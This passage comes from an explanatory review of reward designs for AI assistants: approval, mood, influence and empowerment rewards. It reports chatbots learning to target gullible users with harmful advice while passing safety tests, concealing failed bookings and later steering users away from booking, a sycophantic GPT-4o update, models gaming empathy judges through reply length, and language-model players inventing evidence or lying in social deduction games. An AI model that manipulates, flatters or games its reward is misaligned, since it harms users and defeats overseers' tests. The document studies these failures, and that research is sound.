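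The clues need not be obvious. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were exploitable, and in one version the only difference in their notes was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this difference faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullibility. In another version the users' opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by their next reply, and it made more mistakes. In this version and one with only subtle differences between the opening messages, about 75% of conversations with exploitable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with ordinary users, who hadn't rewarded the harmful advice they got.

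### Safety tests and attempted fixes

Standard tests mostly missed this behavior. One measures toxicity by having a model complete each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times and counting the sentences with at least one toxic completion. The original chatbot scored 12%, the therapy-talk chatbot trained only on exploitable users scored 18%, and the one trained with 2% exploitable users scored 10%. Another test measures sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, by checking how far a model's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. The scores were 0.14 for the original, 0.21 after training only on exploitable users, and 0.13 with the 2% mixture. The tests include no users like the gullible Mateo, so a chatbot that targets such people has no occasion to misbehave.

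Reading the chatbot's reasoning didn't help much either. When a model trained on therapy conversations wrote out its reasoning before replying, it occasionally seemed to be planning to manipulate the user. More often it rationalized the harmful advice as good for the user, and the reasoning almost never led it to withhold that advice.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the test results, which would have misled a developer who relied on them. A therapy-talk chatbot trained this way scored 4% for toxicity, a third of the original figure, but still encouraged people's harmful habits.

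The second fix used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked well in every setting. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

In the booking-assistance setting, the researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the error messages and that hiding an error was a form of deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but it began to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. When the ticket system failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. Each sentence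 of the reply was defensible, but the user never learned that the system was down.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

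OpenAI explained what had happened in a post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward for approval, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT, along with several other changes. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the shift worse because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

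Before OpenAI released the model, some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model was ready measured sycophancy. The company relied on the evaluations and the trial, and released the model. The trial could not have served as an independent check, because it measured whether users liked the model, and the new reward had trained the model to be liked.

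This is the best-known case involving real users, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than the simulated experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

There is less evidence about the effects of rewarding engagement. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on companion apps. They note that the makers of these apps were among the few publicly known to train on user feedback, and that one did so to keep people talking. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but companion apps also attract lonely people and invite intimate conversation, either of which could explain the cases on its own.

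### Do people rate the worse answer higher?

If people usually gave poor ratings to flattery and bad advice, a reward for approval would discourage both. Data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bears on whether they do. Sharma and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for ones that could lead someone to believe something false, make a value judgement that isn't really their own, or act against their own values. They call this "situational disempowerment", which is different from a low score for empowerment in bits.

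Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some conversations, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send these messages word for word.

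Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline, for all three kinds of disempowerment. On a set of artificial prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

The share of thumbs-up fell below the baseline when there were signs of actual harm, where users seemed to have adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs or acted against their own values. Some people who had sent messages written by the assistant later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". So a later rating may be more reliable than an immediate one, at least for actions. It would probably help less with false beliefs, since someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no obvious reason to regret the conversation that confirmed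 it.

These comparisons are observational, so something else about the conversations could have raised their ratings. The authors also acknowledge that many people may want to defer to an assistant, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Experiments give stronger evidence about flattery. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

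The sycophantic model may have left people less inclined to make peace because it was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. The effect was not limited to vulnerable or inexperienced users. People rated this model higher and were more willing to use it again, which predicts engagement, so rewarding either approval or engagement would have favoured it. Neither reward would have accounted for the harm to the other person, who did not rate the model.

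Immediate approval is sometimes a misleading signal for personal advice, though the evidence doesn't suggest that it misleads in most conversations. A thumbs-down for code that doesn't run, for example, is a good signal. But the 2% experiment shows why a low overall rate of misleading approval isn't very reassuring if a model can tell which conversations are the exceptions.

### A simulated person's mood as the reward

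One response is to reward how people feel instead of how they rate a reply. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model more empathetic by rewarding it for the happiness of simulated people.

The simulated person is another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which plays a character with a personality, a history, a problem and a hidden wish, such as wanting someone to listen. The character has an emotion score from 0 to 100. After each reply, the simulator considers what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the hidden wish and how the character would feel about it. It then raises or lowers the score by up to 10 points and writes the character's next message. The conversation ends when the score reaches the top, when it falls so low that the character gives up, or when the turns run out. If e is the score at the end, the reward is

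r = e / 100.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 new ones. Its average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models available. The share of conversations that reached the top score rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Its score on a standard mathematics test fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

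Wang and colleagues thought this reward was hard to hack. The simulator works out each change in mood by reasoning from the character's history and goals, so anyone can read why the score changed, which isn't possible with an ordinary preference model. The characters want different things, so no single trick should please them all. The researchers also found that the rise in scores didn't track the length of the model's replies. The model came to use much more praise and deep empathy while still giving little advice, and they took this as a sign of real empathy rather than a search for shortcuts.

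The first reason is weaker than the word "verifiable" in the paper's title suggests. A program can verify the answer to a sum by comparing it with the correct answer, but there is no correct answer for the mood of an invented character. The score is the opinion of a language model told to play a part, and that opinion can be wrong even if the model writes down its reasons. Earlier work had found that such scores agree well with established psychological measures of empathy. But that agreement might not last once a model has trained on the score, since training gives it many chances to find where the two diverge.

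The variety of characters rules out some crude strategies. A model that only flattered people should do badly with the 66 characters who want to reflect on their own behaviour, or the 66 who want a critical analysis of what went wrong. However, another 66 believe that they are blameless and want to hear it, and 57 want praise for what they did. For these 123 characters, about a quarter of the training set, the simulator's instructions reward validation whether or not the character deserves it, which builds sycophancy into the training target.

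The standard simulator also seems to have been lenient. The researchers say it may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply misses what the character wanted. They built a stricter version that responds well only when a reply addresses the character's goal. It accepted 33.1% of supportive moves, compared with 52.4% for the standard one. The model trained against the stricter version scored lower on the ordinary test, at 66.4 instead of 79.2.

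The researchers favour an innocent explanation for that result, which is that a beginner learns little from a partner who is almost never satisfied. When they tested both models on the stricter characters, the one trained with the lenient simulator still scored higher, 59.6 to 44.7. This is good evidence for their view, because a model that had learned only to exploit leniency should have lost that advantage.

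The rise in praise and the scarcity of advice are harder to interpret, because a model would show the same pattern whether it was becoming more understanding or more flattering. The researchers had a language model grade the trained models on empathy, insight, advice, guidance and style. The grades improved, but none of these criteria measures whether the comfort was deserved. A direct test would present the model with pairs of characters who both insist they are blameless, when only one is, and check whether it treats them differently.

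A more basic limitation is that these characters have no lives outside the conversation. The home assistant could make its owner happier by getting his knee treated, but good advice can't give these characters a better week at work. The reward measures only how a reply makes the character feel at the time, so it can't distinguish lasting help from a pleasant chat. RLVER doesn't show, however, that the model learned to manipulate anyone.

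### Judges of empathy

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, criticise simulators like this one for using the same language model to play the person and to give the score. They worry that the two roles will collude, and in their own tests they gave them to separate models. For training, they did without a user's reaction altogether. Their chatbot, a companion with 32 billion parameters, earned its reward from two judges:

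total reward = empathy reward + human-likeness reward.

The empathy judge infers from the conversation what sort of person the user is, then predicts whether the chatbot's reply would suit them better than a reference reply. The empathy reward therefore targets approval indirectly, through a prediction of what this user would prefer. The other judge assesses whether the reply reads as if a human wrote it.

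Several of the judges that the team tried failed once a chatbot began training against them:

| Judge | Accuracy on test examples | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness: general models with instructions | 42–51% | Strange text that fooled the judge |
| Human-likeness: trained, sees only the reply | 91% | Natural-sounding replies that ignored logic |
| Human-likeness: trained, sees the whole conversation | 89% | A better balance of the two |
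| Empathy: gives a single score | 98% | Replies grew to the maximum length |
| Empathy: reasons first, compares with a reference | 93% | Steady improvement |

Accuracy was a poor guide to which judge would resist exploitation. The most accurate empathy judge was the one the chatbot exploited within a few steps. Its training data paired good replies with worse, usually shorter ones, so the judge had learned to favour length. This bias rarely matters when a judge marks a fixed set of examples, but it matters a lot when a chatbot produces thousands of new replies and keeps whatever scores well.

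Two changes delayed the exploitation but did not stop it. One required the scoring judge to compare each reply with a reference, and the exploitation then began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. The other replaced the judge's graded score with a yes or no. Only the judge that reasoned before deciding avoided the runaway growth in reply length. Excessive length is easy to notice, however. A chatbot that had learned to tell each user what they wanted to hear would show no such obvious sign, and a judge that rewards replies for suiting the user's personality might well score such replies highly.

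The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 difficult simulated conversations, while the model it started from succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these conversations and had also written the reference replies that the chatbot learned to beat, so the result partly measures how well the chatbot learned to write replies that Gemini rates highly. Zhang and colleagues' scoring penalised inappropriate remarks, such as lecturing and indifference, but a chatbot can avoid both by agreeing warmly with everything.

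## Rewards for influencing what others do

An influence reward rewards an agent for changing what others do, whereas a chatbot that learns from ratings changes what people do only as a by-product of pleasing them. In experiments by Jaques and colleagues, an influence reward helped artificial agents cooperate.

### Measuring influence

Suppose that agent A acts and agent B responds. A works out how likely B is to take each possible action, given what A has just done. It then does the same for everything that A might have done, and averages the results, weighting each of its possible actions by how likely it was to choose it. The average describes how B would behave without knowing A's choice. A's reward is the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

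c = Σ p(b | a) · log₂ [ p(b | a) / p(b) ].

Here a is what A did, the sum runs over B's possible actions b, p(b | a) is the probability of b after a, and p(b) is the average. This gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when A's action makes no difference to B. If there are several other agents, A adds up their gaps. A's full reward is αe + βc, where e is the reward from the task and the designer chooses the weights α and β.

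Say that B is driving towards a fork in the road. B turns left with probability 0.9 if A signals and 0.1 if A doesn't, and A signals half the time, so the average is 0.5. When A signals, it earns

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

A earns the same by not signalling, because that sends B to the right just as reliably. A's average reward is therefore also 0.53 bits. Jaques and colleagues prove that this average equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much you learn about one action by knowing the other. Empowerment also uses mutual information, but between someone's actions and their own future situation.

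### Warnings, lies and roadblocks

The calculation does not depend on how A influences B. A might truthfully warn B that the bridge on the right-hand road has collapsed, lie that it has collapsed, or say nothing and park a lorry across the road. If B's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in each case, A earns 0.53 bits in all three. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the general point that the reward is for causal effect, regardless of whether the effect benefits either agent.

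The formula does not reward A for the abuse of blocking the road every day, because A's action today is then the same as its average behaviour and the gap is zero. A scores only when B could not have predicted its action. This rewards A for passing on news that B doesn't have, but also for acting unpredictably for no reason. If A tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to park the lorry in the road, it earns 0.53 bits a day.

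All of this follows from the formula, but a learning agent's actual behavior will depend on its options and on how the other agents learn.

### Apples, a river and a box

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games for five agents, in which each apple is worth 1 point to whoever picks it. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, so greedy picking strips the orchard. Agents can also fire a beam at each other. The agent that fires loses 1 point, and any agent that is hit loses 50.

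The main comparison was with agents trained with a standard method, A3C, and rewarded only for their own apples. Of the three kinds of influence agent, the basic kind had access to the other agents' policies during training, the second could also send messages, and the third learned to predict what others would do and calculated its influence from those predictions. The table gives the final reward for the whole group, and includes results from an earlier design by Hughes and colleagues that penalised agents whose rewards differed too much from the group's.

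| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, own apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for inequality | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, with messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every influence version beat A3C in both games, but only three of the six results beat those of agents penalized for inequality. The researchers reported results for the best settings they found and discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer picker makes the orchard last longer and inflates the total.

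The influence reward itself seems to have helped, beyond the benefit of seeing what others were doing. Agents that could see the others' actions but had no influence reward did better than plain A3C but eventually did worse than the basic influence agents.

In the best basic version of Cleanup, only one of the five agents earned reward for influencing others. The others wandered while waiting for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. A neighbour that couldn't see the apple patch could therefore learn from the influencer's movements whether there were apples to pick. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the dance bees use to tell one another where to find food.

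They also built a simpler test in which one agent was trapped in a box and the other could either open it or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. The A3C agent never opened the box, while the influence agent did so in 88% of runs. Letting an agent out of a box changes its behaviour a great deal, so the reward worked as intended. But the test offered only one dramatic way to affect the other agent, and that way also helped it.

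In Cleanup and Harvest, agents could influence others in an unkind way by firing a beam, but they lost points each time they fired. In the best basic version of Cleanup, the measure of influence could not exceed 1 for each agent affected, and its weight was 0.146. An agent that influenced all four others as strongly as possible would have earned less than 0.6 points in a single step, which is less than it would have lost by firing if points from the task counted in full. Jaques and colleagues report no lying or obstruction in any of these experiments, but the agents might have behaved differently if they could have coerced others with little loss of points.

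They also tried rewarding agents for everyone's apples instead. Group totals rose, but the points were split very unequally among the agents. In Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 points left at least one agent with a score of zero or below.

### Why influence turned out to be helpful

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might influence others in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the game and the weights. They argue that messages avoid this problem. In their second experiment, each agent sent one of a few symbols at every step. The influence reward trained only the part of the agent that chose symbols, while the part that chose movements learned from apples and fines. A listener gained nothing by being influenced and could ignore the symbols. It would learn to act on a symbol only if doing so brought it more reward, so a speaker could gain influence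 only by being useful to the listener.

The results fit this explanation. Influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, as expected if listeners responded only when a message was worth acting on. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starting points, agents that were influenced more often also tended to get more reward from the game, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The messages may not have caused the higher reward, since training that went well for other reasons might have raised both influence and reward.

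The explanation doesn't cover the first experiment. In that experiment's best setting for Cleanup, the influenced agents also received the influence reward, which gave them a reason to be easily swayed.

Even with messages, the protection depends on the listener learning from experience. Jaques and colleagues note that a liar would lose its influence over repeated encounters, but might not in a single one. The old man with the home assistant is worse off than the apple pickers. If he hears from the hospital only through the assistant, he cannot check what it tells him, and he may never find out that a reassuring message was false. He also cannot easily move somewhere else.

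### Listeners who cannot check

The clearest recorded case of deception with an influence reward comes from a version of the game Among Us. One player, the imposter, secretly kills the others, called crewmates. When somebody finds a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models to play as crewmates. After each message, the game polled the living crewmates on whom they would eject, and the speaker's reward was

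(total belief in the true imposter after the message) − (total belief before it).

If a message raises the probability that each of three crewmates assigns to the true imposter from 0.2 to 0.5, the speaker earns a reward of 0.9. This design is more careful than a plain influence reward because it counts only influence towards the truth. The researchers also trained crewmates to identify the imposter from what they saw and heard. Crewmates given both kinds of training won twice as often as those trained only on the game's rewards, although the speaking reward accounted for a fairly small part of the gain.

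The crewmates sometimes made up evidence and used whatever was most convincing to get the right player ejected. This exposes a gap in the argument about useful messages, because a message can be useful to a listener without being honest. A crewmate who votes out the real killer because of an invented sighting is better off for having listened, so a listener that learns from results has no reason to stop listening.

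The reward may not have caused the lying, because the untrained model also invented things, and Sarkar and colleagues could not tell whether the small models were simply bad at remembering what they had seen. But the reward depended on where the votes were heading, so an invented sighting that moved them received the same reward as a real one.

The researchers trained the imposters with this reward's sign reversed, so they gained by drawing suspicion away from themselves. The imposters learned to accuse innocent players in the same style as the crewmates. Crewmates who hadn't witnessed the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter. Still, crewmates trained against such imposters won slightly more than half of their games, so listeners who can't check a claim aren't helpless if they have had practice with liars.

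Developers have a practical reason to use rewards like these. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding language models only for winning gave unreliable results. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training and then fell to 0.38. Rewarding specific effects, such as shifting other players' votes, did teach models to produce them, but the gains depended heavily on how the researchers defined the reward. Human judges also rated the trained models' behaviour as more persuasive and more socially useful.

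### Listeners who cannot ignore or refuse

Being free to ignore a message does not fully protect a learner from whoever controls it. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that sees its situation plus a message with no bearing on its task. An adversary controls only the message. The paper proves that the adversary has no effect on a learner that keeps a separate record for every situation, and that a learner certain to find the best policy eventually will still find it, though perhaps more slowly.

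Neural networks lack this immunity, because training a network on one situation also changes how it responds to others. In simple control tasks, the adversary's messages kept these learners from doing well. In another test, the adversary used messages to create a false association during training, then exploited it to steer a simulated robot arm to a target it chose. Lu and colleagues trained these adversaries to do harm or take control, not just to have influence. The experiments therefore show that a learner may be unable to ignore a useless message, but they don't show that rewarding an agent for influence would lead it to exploit this.

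Agents that have stopped learning are even easier to mislead. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) took the measure of influence used by Jaques and colleagues and adapted it for sabotage. Ten small robots had to gather in one place, but the researchers deliberately rewarded one of them for keeping the group apart and steering the others towards bad actions. In a trial with real robots, this adversary lured one robot away from the group, which no rival method managed. The other robots' policies were fixed, so they could not learn to stop responding to it.

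No experiment described here has tested an influence reward on somebody who can't refuse, so the danger of force is still only inferred from the formulas. In the original version, the reward depends on what the other agent does, so an agent that locks the front door earns nothing as long as the old man keeps trying the handle exactly as before. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead measures influence on the other agent's next situation, and adds it to a reward for the whole team. A would then no longer need B's cooperation at the fork, because shoving B's car to the left would count as influence, and only the team reward might discourage it.

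### Rewarding influence that helps

Influence can also be useless without being harmful. *PMIC* (2022) found that agents trained to maximise mutual information could get stuck in poor joint behaviour. In a rescue task, agents that coordinated on the wrong targets scored as high on this measure as those that coordinated on the right one, and sometimes higher. Li and colleagues note that an agent can also raise mutual information without changing what others do, by choosing actions after which others are easy to predict. They removed that part of the measure from their attack because it weakened the attack.

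An influence reward may also encourage an agent to stay close to others. When agents had to rely on their own predictions of others, Jaques and colleagues rewarded them only for influencing agents in view, and acknowledged that this might keep agents close together. In *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues doubted that it would. In their tests, agents that learned to predict others met them no more often than agents that didn't, so the researchers rewarded agents directly for having others in sight. This improved cooperation in their games, but the same reward would give a home assistant a reason to follow its owner from room to room.

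The more promising repair is to take account of what happens to the agent being influenced. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) measures influence on the rewards that other agents can expect, instead of on their actions. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) also looks at influence on others' rewards and uses it as a means of reciprocation. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, combine several of these ideas in one formula. Agent j's reward is the sum, over every other agent k, of

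α · (influence on k's actions) + β · (influence on k's actions) × (k's reward) + γ · (change in k's expected future reward).

The α term is the original influence reward. The new β term distinguishes the warning from the lie. If B gains 1 point by avoiding the broken bridge and loses 1 point by making a needless detour, then with β = 1, A earns 0.53 for the honest warning and loses 0.53 for the lie.

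Kölle and colleagues tested the terms one at a time in a game where four agents could either consume goods or explore, which eventually raised production for everybody. Agents with any one of the terms earned more than agents with curiosity alone, and those with the β term earned the most and varied the least. But in the β version, k's reward counted only k's curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, not what k consumed. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the β term makes agents good for one another.

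The details of the calculation create further problems. Kölle and colleagues compare the action an agent took with an even average over the actions it didn't take. At the fork, this removes the safeguard against permanent obstruction, and A would receive about 2.5 bits every day for a lorry that never moved. Their best β version also used a measure of influence that is negative when A has made B's action less likely. If B ignores A's advice and comes to harm, the product of the two negative numbers is positive, and A is rewarded for the accident. This couldn't happen in the experiment, because the curiosity bonus is never negative, but it could with a reward that includes losses.

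A designer who uses the β term with a person also has to decide what counts as that person's reward. If it is the contentment score from the kitchen camera, the assistant would earn a high reward by persuading the old man to take a sedative.

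## Rewards for another person's empowerment

An empowerment reward depends on what a person is able to do, not on what they feel or whether they take advice. Sedating the old man or locking his front door would lower his assistant's score, because either would limit what he can do. Empowerment therefore looks safer to reward than happiness or influence. But the assistant's score also falls when the man gives up options himself, as people do whenever they commit to something.

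### Counting what a person can do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced empowerment as a goal that would suit almost any agent, whatever its body or its task. They treated an agent's actions as messages that pass through the world, and asked how much information could get through. For a person in situation s, the definition is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

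Here A is the sequence of the person's next few actions, S′ is the situation they end up in, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I is the uncertainty about where the person will end up, minus the uncertainty that remains once you know what they did. Someone adrift on a raft without a paddle might end up anywhere on the lake, but has no empowerment, because their actions don't affect where they end up. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions, so it doesn't depend on their goals.

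Suppose a woman in a maze can reliably reach any of 8 squares in her next few moves, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. One of those squares is the entrance to a tunnel with her goal at the far end. Inside the tunnel she can reach only 2 squares, which lowers her empowerment to 1 bit. An assistant rewarded for her empowerment could block the entrance with a boulder, leaving her 7 squares, or about 2.81 bits. Blocking the entrance reduces the assistant's reward by 0.19 bits at every step, while letting her in reduces it by 2 bits for every step she spends inside. The reward doesn't account for her goal, so the assistant earns more by blocking the tunnel if she would otherwise spend more than about a tenth of her time there.

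In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which something like this happened. They rewarded a simulated assistant for keeping as many places as possible within another agent's reach. The assistant opened a door for the other agent. It also moved aside to let that agent into a tunnel with a high reward at the end, but only when it planned far enough ahead; otherwise it stood in the way. A longer planning horizon would help the woman too, since given enough moves she can walk back out of the tunnel and reach everything in the room, but it wouldn't help if the tunnel had a door that locked behind her.

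### Help without knowing the goal

Designers accept this blind spot about goals because guessing a person's goal is risky. Most assistive machines infer what someone is trying to do from their behaviour and then help them do it, which can make matters worse if the guess is wrong. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", proposed the reward

R = R_original + c · E_human.

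The first term covers general requirements, such as not bumping into things. The second is the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight c, which the designer chooses. In their example, heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway. A robot could carry the person to the other end or clear a path. They favour clearing the path because the person then decides where to go.

Their first test simulated this on a grid. A person headed straight for a goal, but blocks too heavy for the person to move stood in the way. The assistant could move the blocks and see everything except the goal. Du and colleagues compared the empowerment assistant with one that inferred the goal by updating the probability of each candidate as the person moved. They ran 100 trials with random goals, counting a trial as a failure if the person hadn't arrived after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and the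 average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers goal, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

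Inferring the goal was faster when the list of candidates was short and correct. Otherwise the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, and both stayed there until time ran out. An empowerment assistant would have moved that block, because it was in the person's way. The grid was a fairly easy test for empowerment, though, since it was mostly open and reaching a goal seldom left the person with much less freedom.

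### The lander that hovers

Du and colleagues then tested the idea on real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An artificial copilot could override the player's commands. Its inputs were the craft's motion and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags.

Calculating empowerment exactly was too slow during play, so the researchers used a proxy. They simulated 10 random sequences of actions from the craft's current position and measured the variance of its final positions. With this proxy, at least 99% of trials in the block grid had still succeeded, though they took more steps. The proxy assumes that random disturbances are about the same everywhere. Gusty air would scatter the craft widely and produce a high score, even though the pilot has less control there.

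Each of the 20 participants played 50 rounds with a copilot trained on landing successfully plus the empowerment bonus, weighted at 0.001, and 50 rounds with a copilot trained without the bonus. They did not know how the two differed, and the researchers varied the order. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. Participants also found that it made parts of the task easier. They rated their feeling of control higher with the bonus (4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of questions. In their comments, they said the copilot reduced their sideways control but made the craft steadier.

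This result depended on the small weight. As Du and colleagues raised it, the copilot concentrated more on stability, and when the weight was too high, it tended to override the player and only hover. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose landing earns 100 points, running out of time loses 100, and a hovering craft has a variance of 100 at each of 1,000 steps, while a craft on the ground has none. Ignoring the bonus earned on the way down, landing totals 100 points. With a weight of 0.001, hovering until time runs out earns a bonus of 100 and loses 100 for the timeout, so it totals 0 and landing scores higher. With a weight of 0.01, the bonus is 1,000 and hovering totals 900, so the copilot scores higher by keeping the player in the air.

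Copilots can also prevent landings without an empowerment reward. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) had eight people play a version of the game with a copilot trained on an expert's flights, with the landing site removed from the data. The copilot nudged every command towards something the expert might have done. Players succeeded in 14% of flights on their own and 68.2% with the copilot. But 13.8% of flights with the copilot ran out of time, which none did when people flew alone. Hovering alone therefore doesn't show that an empowerment reward is the cause. The evidence from Du and colleagues is more specific, because the hovering appeared when they raised the reward's weight, although they don't report how often it happened.

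McMahan and colleagues largely solved the problem by letting the copilot act only when its command was better than the player's for every possible landing site. Successful landings rose to 91.7%, and timeouts fell to 0.1%. Players also felt that their commands had more effect than with the constantly active copilot. This rule still overrides players, but only when doing so helps with every goal on the designer's list, which would omit unusual goals such as practising crashes.

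### Options that people want to spend

The hovering copilot is oddly paternalistic in that it takes the controls from the pilot to preserve the pilot's options, supposedly for the pilot's own good. Landing ends those options because the pilot's commands have no effect once the craft is down, so a copilot rewarded only for the pilot's empowerment will oppose it.

Many ordinary choices also reduce a person's later options. If the old man sells his house to move in with his son, he can't easily go back. If he pays for his granddaughter's wedding, he can no longer spend the money on anything else. Stephen Zhao, who had considered doing research on human empowerment, gives the examples of tourists who go deep under the ocean in a submarine and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree. These people want to commit to a decision and its consequences. The protester probably wouldn't want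 an assistant to loosen the rope, because a protest that she could leave at any moment would carry less weight.

The reward also biases the assistant against risky choices. Suppose that surgery on his knee would raise the man's empowerment from 3 bits to 3.05, because he could manage the stairs again, but carries a 2% risk of death. The expected value, which leaves out the pain in his knee, is 0.98 × 3.05, or about 2.99 bits, so the assistant would prefer that he not have the surgery.

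Changing how far ahead the assistant looks replaces one problem with another. Zhao points out that a short horizon makes the assistant myopic, while a long one gives it a reason to stop people from ever spending their money. A fixed cutoff also produces strange behaviour near the cutoff. The same horizon that let the agent enter the tunnel in the maze could lead the assistant to stop the old man from paying for the wedding.

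### A substitute for Asimov's laws

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) is an earlier attempt to protect people without defining what is good for them. Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws require robots to protect humans from harm, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani wanted robots to follow the spirit of these laws without having to understand words like "harm", which even human lawyers argue over. They proposed measuring three kinds of potential influence. A robot would look after itself by maintaining its own empowerment, protect its human partner by maintaining that person's empowerment, and stay responsive by maintaining the partner's influence over the robot.

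One advantage of using empowerment is that a robot needs no definition of injury to work out that someone with a broken leg can do less. The same calculation applies to robots with very different bodies and in situations that nobody foresaw. A robot can also tell that it shouldn't switch itself off in an emergency when it has to act to prevent damage.

Salge and Polani also use a cliff to explain that empowerment concerns potential actions. An agent might like to be in a place from which it could jump, because that adds an option, but it would not jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back. This is reasonable for a robot looking after itself. By the same reasoning, a robot looking after someone else's options would welcome a hang-glider pilot's arrival at the top of the cliff but stop him from taking off.

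Rewarding the pilot's influence over the robot would favor letting go, since a robot that ignores his order to do so becomes less responsive to him. The outcome depends on how the designer weighs the two considerations. Salge and Polani did not present their measures as a complete ethics, and regarded them as secondary to the robot's main job. This secondary role limits the damage, much as a small weight does in the lander.

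### Is empowerment almost all we need?

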